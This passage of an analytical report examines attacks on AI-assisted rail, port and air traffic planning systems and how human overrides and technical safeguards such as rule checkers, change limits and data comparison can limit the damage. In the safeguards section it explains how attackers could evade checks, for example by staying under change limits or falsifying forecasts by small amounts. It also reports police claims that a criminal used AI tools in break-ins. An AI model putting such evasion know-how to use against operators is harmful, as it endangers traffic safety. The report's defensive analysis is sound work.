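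On 27 February, after the invasion had begun, the group made the larger claim that it had encrypted data on the railway's "routing and switching devices", stopped some trains in three places and forced staff to control traffic manually. A former railway employee said that the hackers had damaged a traffic control system, which the railway had since restored. Bloomberg News could not verify the group's claims (Gallagher, 2022, *Hackers in Belarus claim to have disrupted trains*).

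The phrase "routing and switching devices" is also ambiguous. It could mean equipment that sets routes for trains, or the routers and switches in an ordinary computer network. Disabling the network devices could cut off a control room without changing any signals.

By July, the former employee estimated that the railway had repaired 90% of its systems. He said that the hacking, combined with physical sabotage by another opposition group, had disrupted Russian military transport for a week in March. That claim is also unverified. *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2022) reports that the railway announced 50 extra ticket offices while it restored its systems, which confirms damage to ticketing but not to train control.

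If the former employee is right about the traffic control system, this case comes closest of these to an attack on a planning system. Even so, the hackers made conventional software unavailable, and nobody has reported that they made it produce wrong output.

### What the European figures count

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025. Transport accounted for 8% of them (about 660), behind public administration and business services, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Across all sectors, 51.3% were denial-of-service attacks and 39.5% involved unauthorised access. A denial-of-service attack can block a booking website or cut off a data feed, but it does not let the attacker rewrite a schedule.

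ENISA collected most of this data from open sources, so the data probably overstates the share of attacks that the attackers publicized. Activist groups usually announce that they have blocked an airport's website, while an intruder who wants to alter berth assignments has good reason to keep the attack secret.

An earlier ENISA study (2023) covered only transport, from January 2021 to October 2022. Ransomware made up 38% of the threats it identified, threats to data 30% and denial-of-service attacks 16%. The 2025 percentages cover every sector, so the two sets of figures do not show whether ransomware against transport has become rarer.

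CyberMaterial reports that ENISA's 2026 comparison of sectors puts railways and shipping among seven whose importance exceeds their ability to defend themselves, while aviation has moved into the group of well-prepared sectors. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* notes that one difficulty for railways and ports is having to connect old control equipment to modern systems.

### Who would want staff not to notice?

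Ideology motivated 57.3% of the incidents that ENISA assessed for 2025, money 29.2% and espionage 6.3%, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*. The ideological attacks had no significant or large-scale impact. The last column of this table is inferred from each group's motives.

| Attacker | Usual motive | Visible or hidden? | Likeliest use of a planning system |
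|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Visible | Make it unavailable and demand a ransom |
| Political groups | Publicity, or pressure on a government | Visible | Stop traffic and announce why |
| States | Intelligence, or preparation for a conflict | Hidden, at least until a crisis | Study traffic and keep access for later |
| Insiders | Private gain or a grievance | Hidden if they want to keep the benefit | Change a priority, a limit or a record |

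Political groups may limit the harm they do because they need public support. The Cyber Partisans said that manual control would slow trains without creating emergencies. Such groups can also be small. A member of the Cyber Partisans told Gallagher that the group had about 60 people, only about ten of whom took part in the hacking.

States have the strongest reason to enter a network long before they want to disrupt it. In February 2024 American security agencies and their allies warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government. The group had entered networks in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors, and had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies judged that the targets made little sense for ordinary spying and that the group wanted to be able to disrupt control equipment in a conflict. China denies involvement.

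States seem particularly interested in shipping. According to Industrial Cyber's *ENISA reports ransomware attacks ‘most prominent’ threat against transport sector*, state-sponsored attackers more often targeted the maritime sector or government transport authorities in 2021 and 2022. CursDeGuvernare also lists shipping among the main targets of China-linked groups in 2025. An intruder who spent a year watching a port's planning system would learn which ships carry military cargo and when the port has no spare berths. That information is useful even if the intruder never changes a schedule, and it would make a later attack more damaging.

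Insiders such as administrators and suppliers' engineers don't need to break in, because they already have accounts. They also know which settings their colleagues check and can see whether a change has worked. Outside attackers can recruit people with inside knowledge. For example, former Belarusian police officers helped the Cyber Partisans interpret stolen government files.

Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* reports ENISA's finding that criminals, activists and state-linked groups increasingly use similar tools and methods, which makes it harder to tell who carried out an attack. Gallagher cites a security researcher who warned that governments can pose as activists, although he thought the Cyber Partisans looked like a genuine grassroots group.

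### What AI changes for attackers

Corrupting a scheduler takes more specialised knowledge than using ready-made ransomware, and AI tools can supply some of that knowledge. Police say the suspect in Ciudad Real used AI tools to learn specialist skills, solve technical problems and get past obstacles during break-ins. They believe this gave him abilities well beyond his previous training. These are police claims about a suspect, not court findings.

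The evidence that AI played a part in the attack on Adif is weaker. The newspaper El Mundo, citing people close to the investigation, reported that a criminal organisation had used a system similar to technology from the American AI developer Anthropic. Renfe has not confirmed this (Dima, 2026, *Renfe, operatorul feroviar public din Spania, atacat cu AI*).

ENISA saw criminals and state-linked groups add AI to their methods during 2025, though often in a supporting role. The Spanish arrest suggests that this support could be substantial a year later, but one case does not show how common this is.

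None of these cases shows that AI helps anyone attack industrial control equipment, such as an interlocking or a crane controller. Office networks run common software with publicly documented weaknesses, while control equipment is more specialised, often decades old and configured for one site. An attacker without a copy to practise on would also risk being discovered at the first mistake, since a fail-safe system may respond by stopping traffic. AI might still help an attacker read manuals or analyse the equipment's software, so the lack of evidence is not a reason for confidence.

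A planning system is probably an easier target for an attacker with AI tools. It usually runs on ordinary servers, so general hacking skills may be enough to get in. If the attacker has enough data to imitate the planning system, AI tools might also help them search for the most damaging change.

### Why is there no reliable yearly probability?

Having no known cases does not mean that the probability is zero. Suppose operators have run AI planners for a combined total of n years without a known corruption. Let p be the yearly chance that someone corrupts a given planner, and d the chance that the public then learns of it. The largest p that fits this record at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

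(1 − p · d)^n = 0.05

If n were 50 years (an invented figure) and every attack became public, p could be as high as 5.8% a year. If only one attack in five became public, p could be as high as 29%. Nobody knows d, the share of attacks that become public, and n depends on which software counts as an AI planner, so the formula gives no useful upper limit.

ENISA's 660 transport incidents are not enough to estimate how likely such an attack is. Most attacks on ticket websites are weak evidence of how likely someone is to alter a train schedule, and dividing by the number of transport organisations at risk would give the wrong rate if only a few of them use AI planners.

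The chance of an attack also changes with events. The Cyber Partisans attacked Belarus's railway when Russian troops began using it, and the attack on Ukraine's railway came in wartime. An average over peaceful years would understate the risk in such periods.

Attacks on different planners are also not independent, because one corrupted update from a shared supplier could affect many operators at once. A yearly average, even if someone could calculate one, would not show that possibility.

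## What does a human override add, and when does it fail?

A human override is a person's power to reject, change or stop an automated decision. It helps when that person can recognise a bad plan and replace it with a better one in time. It adds little when the person relies on the same false data as the software, or when bad plans are so rare that almost every rejection is a mistake.

The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, a simulator study of British railway signallers, accounts by people who design control-room software, and one midair collision. None of it involved deliberate tampering, so what it suggests about a corrupted AI planner is partly inference.

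### Four kinds of override

An operator can give staff power over a planning system in four ways, which differ in what happens if nobody reacts.

| Kind of override | How it works | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A plan takes effect only when someone accepts it | The old plan continues |
| Veto during a time window | A plan takes effect at a deadline unless someone rejects it | The new plan takes effect |
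| Emergency stop | Someone halts the software or the equipment it controls | The software carries on |
| Full takeover | Staff do the software's work themselves | The software carries on or, if it has failed, nobody plans the traffic |

Suppose a corrupted berth planner reassigns ten ships while the only person on shift is on the phone for half an hour. If the port gives that person 15 minutes to veto each change, all ten go ahead, whereas none would if each needed the person's approval. The veto is more convenient on an ordinary day because sound changes also go ahead without anyone's attention.

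An emergency stop needs the least knowledge, since the person only has to see that something is wrong. It suits cranes and trucks, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Halting only the planning software is usually safe, though a person then has to decide the order of trains or ships.

A full takeover is the hardest kind of override. The psychologist Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to replace the software has had no such preparation, and traffic is probably already disrupted.

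### From 35 seconds to seven days

Collision avoidance leaves no time for a second person's approval. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of an accident described below, gives the timing for the airborne collision alarm TCAS above 20,000 feet. When two aircraft are 48 seconds from their closest point, TCAS warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it instructs them to climb or descend, coordinating with the device on the other aircraft so that the two move apart. Its designers assumed that pilots would be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds. A 15-second check with a controller would use up more than 40% of those 35 seconds.

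A train dispatcher may have about a minute. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe the German advisory tool from inside the company that runs it:

1. The software takes a snapshot of the traffic and builds an optimisation problem, often covering the next 20 minutes.
2. A solver searches for the best plan for at most 60 seconds. The software uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible one.
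3. The software compares the plan with the latest train positions and displays its recommendations in a separate window.
4. The dispatcher reads a recommendation, finds the trains on the main screen and decides whether it makes sense.
5. If it does, the dispatcher telephones the signal setter, who controls the signals in that area.

If a dispatcher receives 12 recommendations in 20 minutes and needs two minutes to check and pass on each one, that is 24 minutes of work. Zieger and Richta report that staff leave recommendations unused for this reason, especially in stressful periods with many conflicts.

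Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company plans to build the tool into the main control system. A dispatcher will then accept or reject each recommendation on screen, and accepted ones will go to the signal setter, who can also accept or veto them. The two will need to talk only if they disagree, which will save a lot of phone calls. But agreeing will also be the quickest choice for a busy signal setter, which could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking.

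Flight planners have much more time. They do some of their work, such as spreading flights over the available airspace and assigning controllers, up to seven days ahead, according to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. This leaves ample time to review a recommendation, and SMART's chain of three approvals would be impractical without that time.

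### What can people add?

People fail differently from software, so they may catch errors it misses. If someone falsifies the forecast for the express in the earlier junction example, an optimiser will make the same wrong choice every time. A dispatcher who has just watched the train leave the previous station only three minutes late may wonder why the forecast shows seven. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat variability in human work as a fault to remove, although their own procedures and automation would rarely work without it. But variability also means that one dispatcher accepts a plan another would reject, and it does not help if every dispatcher relies on the falsified forecast.

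Staff also know facts that are missing from the data. ADA-PMB does not consider conflicts in which two journeys need the same train or crew, partly because it lacks the data. A dispatcher might know that the driver of a late regional train is due to take out another service at 10:40, and reject a plan that would hold the first train too long. It is hard to tell whether a rejection reflects such knowledge or habit, and one that seems well founded to the dispatcher can still add delay. Operators could find out by asking for a short reason with each rejection and comparing the outcome with the software's prediction.

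Requiring human approval slows the spread of a bad plan. Suppose a corrupted planner issues one bad instruction a minute and staff need 20 minutes to notice the pattern. A system that acts without approval carries out all 20. If dispatchers must approve each instruction and they reject 70%, only six take effect, but if they reject just 10%, 18 do.

Bainbridge doubted that people could do this checking. If designers can fully specify a decision, she argued, a computer can make it more quickly and consider more factors than a person can. An operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A plan distorted by a false delay of just over a minute would look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control.

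She gave two further reasons why supervision fails. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. People who only supervise also lose the skills they need to take over, even though an unusual fault calls for more skill than normal. She suspected that some automated plants of her time worked well because their supervisors had once run them by hand, an advantage later generations would lack.

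Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Her objection applies most strongly to a port system that acts directly and to dispatching at busy times. It applies less to next week's flight schedule, because planners can recalculate part of it with another program or ask an airline about a number that looks wrong.

The last argument for a human override is that employers and courts can hold a person responsible, but not software. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure he or she had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A dispatcher with a minute to judge a recommendation and no way to check its data can formally refuse it but has little real control. Blaming that dispatcher for a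 failure would also leave its cause uncorrected.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies then make faulty software look acceptable. He would require an organisation to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. It seems fair to ask the same of transport operators.

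### When both checks use the same false data

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automatic check misses 10% of corrupted plans, and a dispatcher who reviews the rest misses 30% of those that reach the screen. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(check misses) × P(person misses, given that the check missed)

which is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. Out of 100 corrupted plans, ten get past the check and the dispatcher catches seven of them.

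This works only if the dispatcher has some other way of noticing the problem. If the screen shows the same false arrival times that caused the check to fail, the dispatcher might miss 90% of the remaining plans instead of 30%, which is a common-cause failure. Then 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%, get through.

More reviewers do not solve the problem if they all look at the same display. One person with independent information would do better than three who share a display. Three people who each miss 90% would let through 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 7.3%, even if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice they might do worse, since each could assume that the others had checked.

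Dispatchers can get independent information by telephoning a train's driver or asking the previous station when the train left. They cannot do this for every recommendation, but they could do it for one in ten, chosen at random. If a call always revealed a false arrival time, they would have an 88% chance of discovering an attack that affected 20 plans, because the chance of checking none of the 20 would be 0.9^20, or 12%. Random checks would probably miss an attacker who falsified only one plan on one important day.

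### One bad recommendation in a thousand

Even a person with good information has a second problem, which is that nearly all recommendations are sound. Suppose one in 1,000 is bad, and a dispatcher rejects 70% of the bad ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 recommendations:

| | Number | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 70 |
| Sound | 99,900 | 4,995 |

The dispatcher rejects 5,065 recommendations and is right about 70 of them, or about 1.4%. A dispatcher who handles 40 recommendations a shift would see a bad one about once every 25 shifts, and would reject about 50 sound ones in that time. Colleagues and managers might reasonably conclude that this dispatcher should trust the software more.

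Rejecting recommendations can still be worthwhile if bad plans do enough harm. Let H be the harm that rejecting a bad plan prevents and C the cost of rejecting a sound one. The rejections pay off if

0.001 × 0.70 × H > 0.999 × 0.05 × C

which means that H must be more than about 71 times C. If rejecting a sound recommendation adds two minutes of delay, rejecting a bad one has to save at least 143 minutes. A corrupted plan that blocks a single-track line could easily cause that much delay, but one that puts two trains in the wrong order at a junction probably would not.

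If an attack makes one recommendation in ten bad, the same dispatcher is right in about 61% of rejections. A warning that someone may have tampered with the software is therefore useful even if it does not identify the false data, because staff then know that their doubts are now much more likely to be justified.

Operators might also focus on the decisions where a mistake would matter most. In *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) estimate how many random mistakes an AI program can make from a given moment before it is likely to lose more than a chosen amount. They run a simulation normally, then again with the next few actions replaced by random ones, and measure the average loss. In the Atari game Beamrider, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the smallest margin for error could have prevented 47% of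 the program's losses.

Suppose dispatching worked the same way, so that 47 of the 100 bad recommendations fell within the most critical 5,000. A dispatcher who reviewed only those 5,000 would reject about 33 bad recommendations and 248 sound ones, so about 12% of the rejections would be correct, up from 1.4%. The workload would fall by 95%, but the dispatcher would catch 33 bad recommendations instead of 70. A railway can't be expected to match the figures from a computer game. An attacker who falsified the data might also make a critical decision look harmless, because the program estimates the margin from the same data.

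### Experiments with controllers, signallers and students

The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Software that recommends an action counts as more automated than software that only analyses information, and software that also carries out the action ranks higher still.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by measured result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

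| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve normal work but make people worse at taking over. The awareness measure included mistakes such as following wrong advice without noticing, so it partly reflects automation bias. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance.

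The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that compared software for analysing information with software that also helped to choose the action. Agreement rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that staff would be better prepared for the failure of a tool that only forecasts congestion than of one that also recommends which train to send first. The −0.90 is based on six experiments at most, and perhaps fewer, because only nine of the 18 tested performance after a breakdown.

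The meta-analysis does not show how much performance people lose, because it compared rankings instead of amounts. The participants were students in all but four experiments. The breakdowns were also complete, so participants knew they had to take over, whereas a dispatcher with a corrupted planner may see nothing wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the researchers' selection of experiments reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any fairly complex workplace.

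Balfe, Sharples and Wilson came closer to a real workplace in *Impact of Automation*. They tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, on a simulator of their own area. Each signaller worked for 30 minutes with automatic route setting, 30 with a simpler system that sent trains along fixed paths, and 30 by hand. Halfway through each session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

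| | Automatic route setting | Fixed paths | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's performance score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Time spent leaning back and watching, per 15 minutes | 6.1 min | 3.9 min | 0.4 min |

Even with the platform closed, workload stayed lowest for signallers using automatic route setting. But they still had to place electronic reminders on signals to stop the software from sending trains to the closed platform, and their workload rating rose from 1.8 to 3.7. The reminders acted as a limited emergency stop, blocking one part of the station while the software kept running everywhere else.

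The experiment gives a good reason to use automation but provides little evidence about corrupted advice, because the signallers knew that the platform had closed and the software lacked that information. Six participants are also too few to show how often signallers in general would catch an error. The time the participants spent leaning back may have been a sensible use of reliable software, or it may have made them slower to notice a subtle fault.

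Imperfect advice has worked less well elsewhere. Balfe and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a program that detected conflicts between aircraft. It improved their performance only when it identified every conflict correctly. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

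No published experiment appears to have given train dispatchers deliberately corrupted recommendations. Such an experiment would not be hard to run in a training simulator. Researchers could show two groups of dispatchers 20 corrupted plans each, mixed in with many sound ones, and give only one group a second source of train positions. If the invented miss rates above were right, the group with the second source would miss about six corrupted plans and the other about 18.

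### Two crews, two rules

On the evening of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The other was a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

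One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. An unexpected flight to nearby Friedrichshafen airport forced him to move between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and the visual alert that should have warned him of a conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe saw an alert on his own display and tried three times to call Zurich but could not get through.

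BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, gives the sequence in UTC, two hours behind local time:

1. **21:34:42.** TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
2. **21:34:49.** The controller instructed the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic.
3. **21:34:56.** The Tupolev's pilots began to descend. In the same second, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain started to comply about two seconds later.
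4. **21:34:59.** A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no duties on this flight, pointed out that the instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
5. **21:35:02.** The pilot flying the Tupolev pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and at 21:35:05 the pilot pushed forward again.
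6. **21:35:10.** TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend faster. Its crew reported the descent to Zurich at 21:35:19, but the controller was busy at the other screen.
7. **21:35:24.** TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot again pointed this out.
8. **21:35:32.** The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. The Tupolev had come down to 34,890 feet, so a Boeing still at 36,000 feet would have passed about 1,100 feet above it. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

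Both crews acted as their airlines had trained them. The Tupolev's manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance, which clearly required pilots to follow TCAS. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control in one place, and elsewhere told pilots to follow it even when a controller said otherwise. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, and his screen did not show it.

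A near-collision had already revealed the problem on 31 January 2001, when a controller in Tokyo confused two Japan Air Lines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS, while the other aircraft followed its TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators sent their recommendations to ICAO a few weeks after Überlingen.

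ICAO's clearer rules, which took effect on 27 November 2003, prohibited pilots from manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. But a written rule does not guarantee the right response. In June 2011, a Germanwings aircraft near Bern, Switzerland, came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another aircraft. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013).

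Überlingen also illustrates Elish's point about blame. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the final report criticised the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, more widely than anyone else, and Skyguide accepted failings in its training and safety management. Earlier in 2004, before the report came out, a man had murdered the controller, apparently in revenge.

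Before the collision, TCAS had current data from both aircraft and had coordinated their movements, while the controller was dividing his attention between two screens. In a dispute over the order of trains, the dispatcher may have better information than the software and usually has longer to decide, so the collision does not prove that software should always outrank people. But people need to know beforehand whose instruction to follow. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the order to climb and the collision, and spent part of that time working out whom to obey.

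Railway plans can also be half-followed, though the results are milder. ADA-PMB divides the network into areas, and the plan for one area can take account of changes recommended in a neighbouring area. If a dispatcher rejects a change that the neighbouring plan relies on, a train may wait for another that is not coming in the expected order. A later calculation should pick up the real order, but staff in both areas need to know about the rejection.

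### What staff need for an override to work

To override a system effectively, a person needs independent information, time, practice, authority and a usable alternative plan, and more of one cannot make up for the absence of another. If each were available on 90% of occasions, independently of the others, all five would be available on only 59% of occasions (0.9^5).

Managers can test whether a dispatcher has independent information by asking which displays would be wrong if a particular data feed were false. If everything the dispatcher can see would be wrong, the override offers little protection against false data in that feed. Train positions from the signalling system could expose a false delay report, and a port's radar could expose a false ship position.

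The design of a system partly determines how long staff have to check its decisions. They have more time if the old plan stays in force during the check than if they must veto a new plan by a short deadline. Bainbridge also suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response the only option. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

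Staff need practice in planning by hand and in spotting bad recommendations. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, training on a simulator. She warned against deliberately making software in live use fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Exercises with corrupted recommendations therefore belong on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because staff rarely see them fail at work.

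People with the authority to override an AI system have to be free to be wrong. In the example above, 98.6% of a dispatcher's rejections were mistaken, although some of the others might have prevented serious disruption. If a manager demanded an explanation for every mistaken rejection, dispatchers would soon accept everything. It would be fairer to judge them on what they could have known at the time, and to examine acceptances as well as rejections.

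Staff also need an alternative when they reject a recommendation. Without one, a dispatcher may leave two trains waiting. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in a power grid control room that presents evidence for and against several options, so that operators can do more than accept or reject one. They argue that this reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust, but give no figures. If false data has distorted every option, staff will need a plan from outside the software, such as the published timetable or yesterday's berth list.

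## Which technical safeguards limit the damage?

Technical safeguards can block a corrupted planner's impossible plans, slow its large changes and help staff return to a version they trust. They are much weaker against a wrong plan that is feasible and changes little. Railway experiments on track data and on software that reads signals provide measurements for some safeguards. The case for the others rests mainly on engineering judgement, illustrated here with invented numbers.

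The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as signals or cranes. The guidance makes voluntary recommendations and reports no test results.

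### A checker that tests every plan

An independent checker is a program, separate from the planner, that tests every plan against fixed rules before the plan takes effect. A port's rules might require each berth to be long and deep enough for its ship, and forbid two ships from using the same stretch of quay at once. If a plan breaks a rule, whether because of an attack, a bug or poor training, the checker rejects it and the old plan stays in force.

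*GURU* (2026) describes such a gate for mission-critical operations. The gate tests an action's predicted effect as well as the action itself. This would matter at a port, where a berth change may be possible now but block another ship six hours later.

Railway engineers already check track data in this way. In 2019, a French high-speed train passed over points at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. Investigators then recommended formal proof tools for checking the data used by the European Train Control System (ETCS). In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe a checker built by their employer, the French company CLEARSY. One of its rules requires beacons in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart.

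One study checked a track layout containing deliberate errors against 42 rules. The layout passed 28 rules and failed 7, and the other 7 had nothing to check. Every failure matched a planted error, so the alarms were correct, but the result does not show how many errors the rules could miss. The run took about five minutes, which is too long for a dispatcher with one minute to decide. Speed depends on the task, though, and the study cites a field demonstration in which a related formal model helped control real trains and responded within 0.14 seconds.

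A checker can enforce only the rules that have been written for it. Lecomte and Germain list 147 rules from the European specifications. Only 43 of these can be checked from track data alone, and engineers had written 22 of those. A wrong rule also lets errors through. When they used a language model to draft rules, some drafts looked plausible but were wrong, so an engineer has to review each one.

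Checkers can also make mistakes, as *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) shows. The researchers simulated a train whose AI read signals from camera images, and they tested two safeguards. One was a checker that used conventional image analysis to confirm each signal the AI reported. The other was a map of known signal positions, which made the train ignore signals reported elsewhere and stop if the AI saw nothing where a signal should be. They ran each combination 500 times.

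| Safeguards in use | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Map | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Both | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without safeguards, the AI kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, so the train was safe but hardly moved. The checker removed every false report but also rejected many correct ones, including real stop signals, which the train could then run past. When the researchers used both safeguards but exempted stop signals from the checker, the share of safe runs rose to 80.4%.

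These percentages come from one shunting yard and a weak AI model, so they do not predict how a scheduler would perform. But they show that engineers must decide what happens after a rejection. Keeping the old plan is usually safe, but not if it sends a ship to a quay that has just closed.

### Why not prove that the AI is safe?

Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a range, not just the tested ones. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks were small, and the proofs covered only selected properties, so they did not show that a network made the right choice in every situation.

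According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the methods still work poorly on large networks and can express only some kinds of property, and those that restrict what a reinforcement-learning program may do also need a simplified but correct model of its surroundings. A learned train scheduler would probably face all three problems, since "a sensible order of trains" is hard to write as a formula.

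Engineers can instead check, while the software is running, whether the conditions for safe operation hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this approach particularly attractive when nobody can fully verify the learned part.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest two such checks for railways. One uses the certificate described earlier, which is the size of data error a decision can tolerate. If the certificate is too small, the software switches to another method or asks a person. At the junction, a dispatcher would decide whenever an error of a few seconds could reverse the order of trains.

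Another check compares incoming data with the conditions engineers designed the model for, such as a range of weather or traffic. This could stop a scheduler from operating outside those conditions. It would not catch an attacker who falsifies an arrival time by four minutes, because the false time would still be well within any reasonable range.

### A berth plan that obeys every rule

A change limit restricts how much of a plan the software may change within a given time. Suppose a port has 50 ships in its berth plan for the next three days. At 14:00 a corrupted planner produces a new plan that moves 20 of them, or 40%. Every berth is long and deep enough for its ship and no two ships overlap, so the plan passes the checker.

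The port also limits automatic changes to 10% of ships an hour, or five ships. The new plan would move 20, so the software holds it for review and leaves the old one in force. A human planner finds no reason for the change and rejects it. The limit stops the attack without anyone having to know how the AI planner was corrupted.

Suppose a storm will close the outer quay at 16:00, and the same 20 ships really have to move. The limit also holds this plan for the planner's approval. If the planner needs three minutes to check each ship, approval takes an hour, half the time available. If nobody is on duty, the software can reassign only ten ships before the storm arrives.

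If storms require such a change six times a year and an attack happens once in 20 years, staff will review 120 genuine plans for every malicious one and may start approving plans out of habit. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare a system's expected false alarms with the number of real problems. Managers who did so here would be able to foresee that risk.

A patient attacker can stay under the limit by moving four ships an hour and still reach the same 20 ships in five hours. The port could add a daily limit of ten ships, measured against the morning's plan, which would stop the attack in its third hour. But if routine changes already affect eight ships a day, a slightly busier day would also trigger a review.

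An attacker could also target the largest ships, because a simple count treats a feeder with 50 containers like a ship with 5,000. Counting containers or hours of delay would be better. The attacker could instead make five trivial changes at the start of every hour, so that all genuine changes have to wait for review. Staff need a way to lift the limit, since undoing a large attack means moving many ships back.

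The 10% figure is only an example, and a port would have to set its own figure using records of ordinary days and storms. The closest advice in the CISA guidance is for AI that updates the logic controlling equipment. For such AI, the guidance recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or added points where a person can intervene.

### Comparing data from separate sources

Input comparison software checks data from one source against another before the scheduler uses it. For example, it can compare the position a ship broadcasts with the position shown on the port's radar.

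It is hard to choose how far two forecasts may differ before the software raises an alarm. Suppose two forecasts of a train's arrival have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 minute. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 minutes. If the alarm is set at three standard deviations, or 4.2 minutes, fewer than three in 1,000 comparisons of untampered forecasts will trigger it. But a false delay of 4 minutes added to one forecast would go undetected more than half the time.

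At the junction, a false delay of just over a minute was enough to reverse the order of trains. An alarm set at 1 minute would go off for almost half of all comparisons of data that no one had falsified. Staff could instead look for a pattern over several days. A false minute added every morning would stand out after about eight mornings by the two-standard-error test used earlier, but this method would miss an attack on a single day.

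When two sources disagree, staff still have to find out which is wrong. A third source can reveal this, but it costs money and helps only if it is independent of the other two.

Some planners, such as Wu and colleagues' ground-delay planner, can tolerate some wrong data. However, the researchers simulated forecasting errors by reducing airport capacities, and did not test the planner against data that an attacker had chosen to do the most harm.

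### A simpler scheduler running alongside

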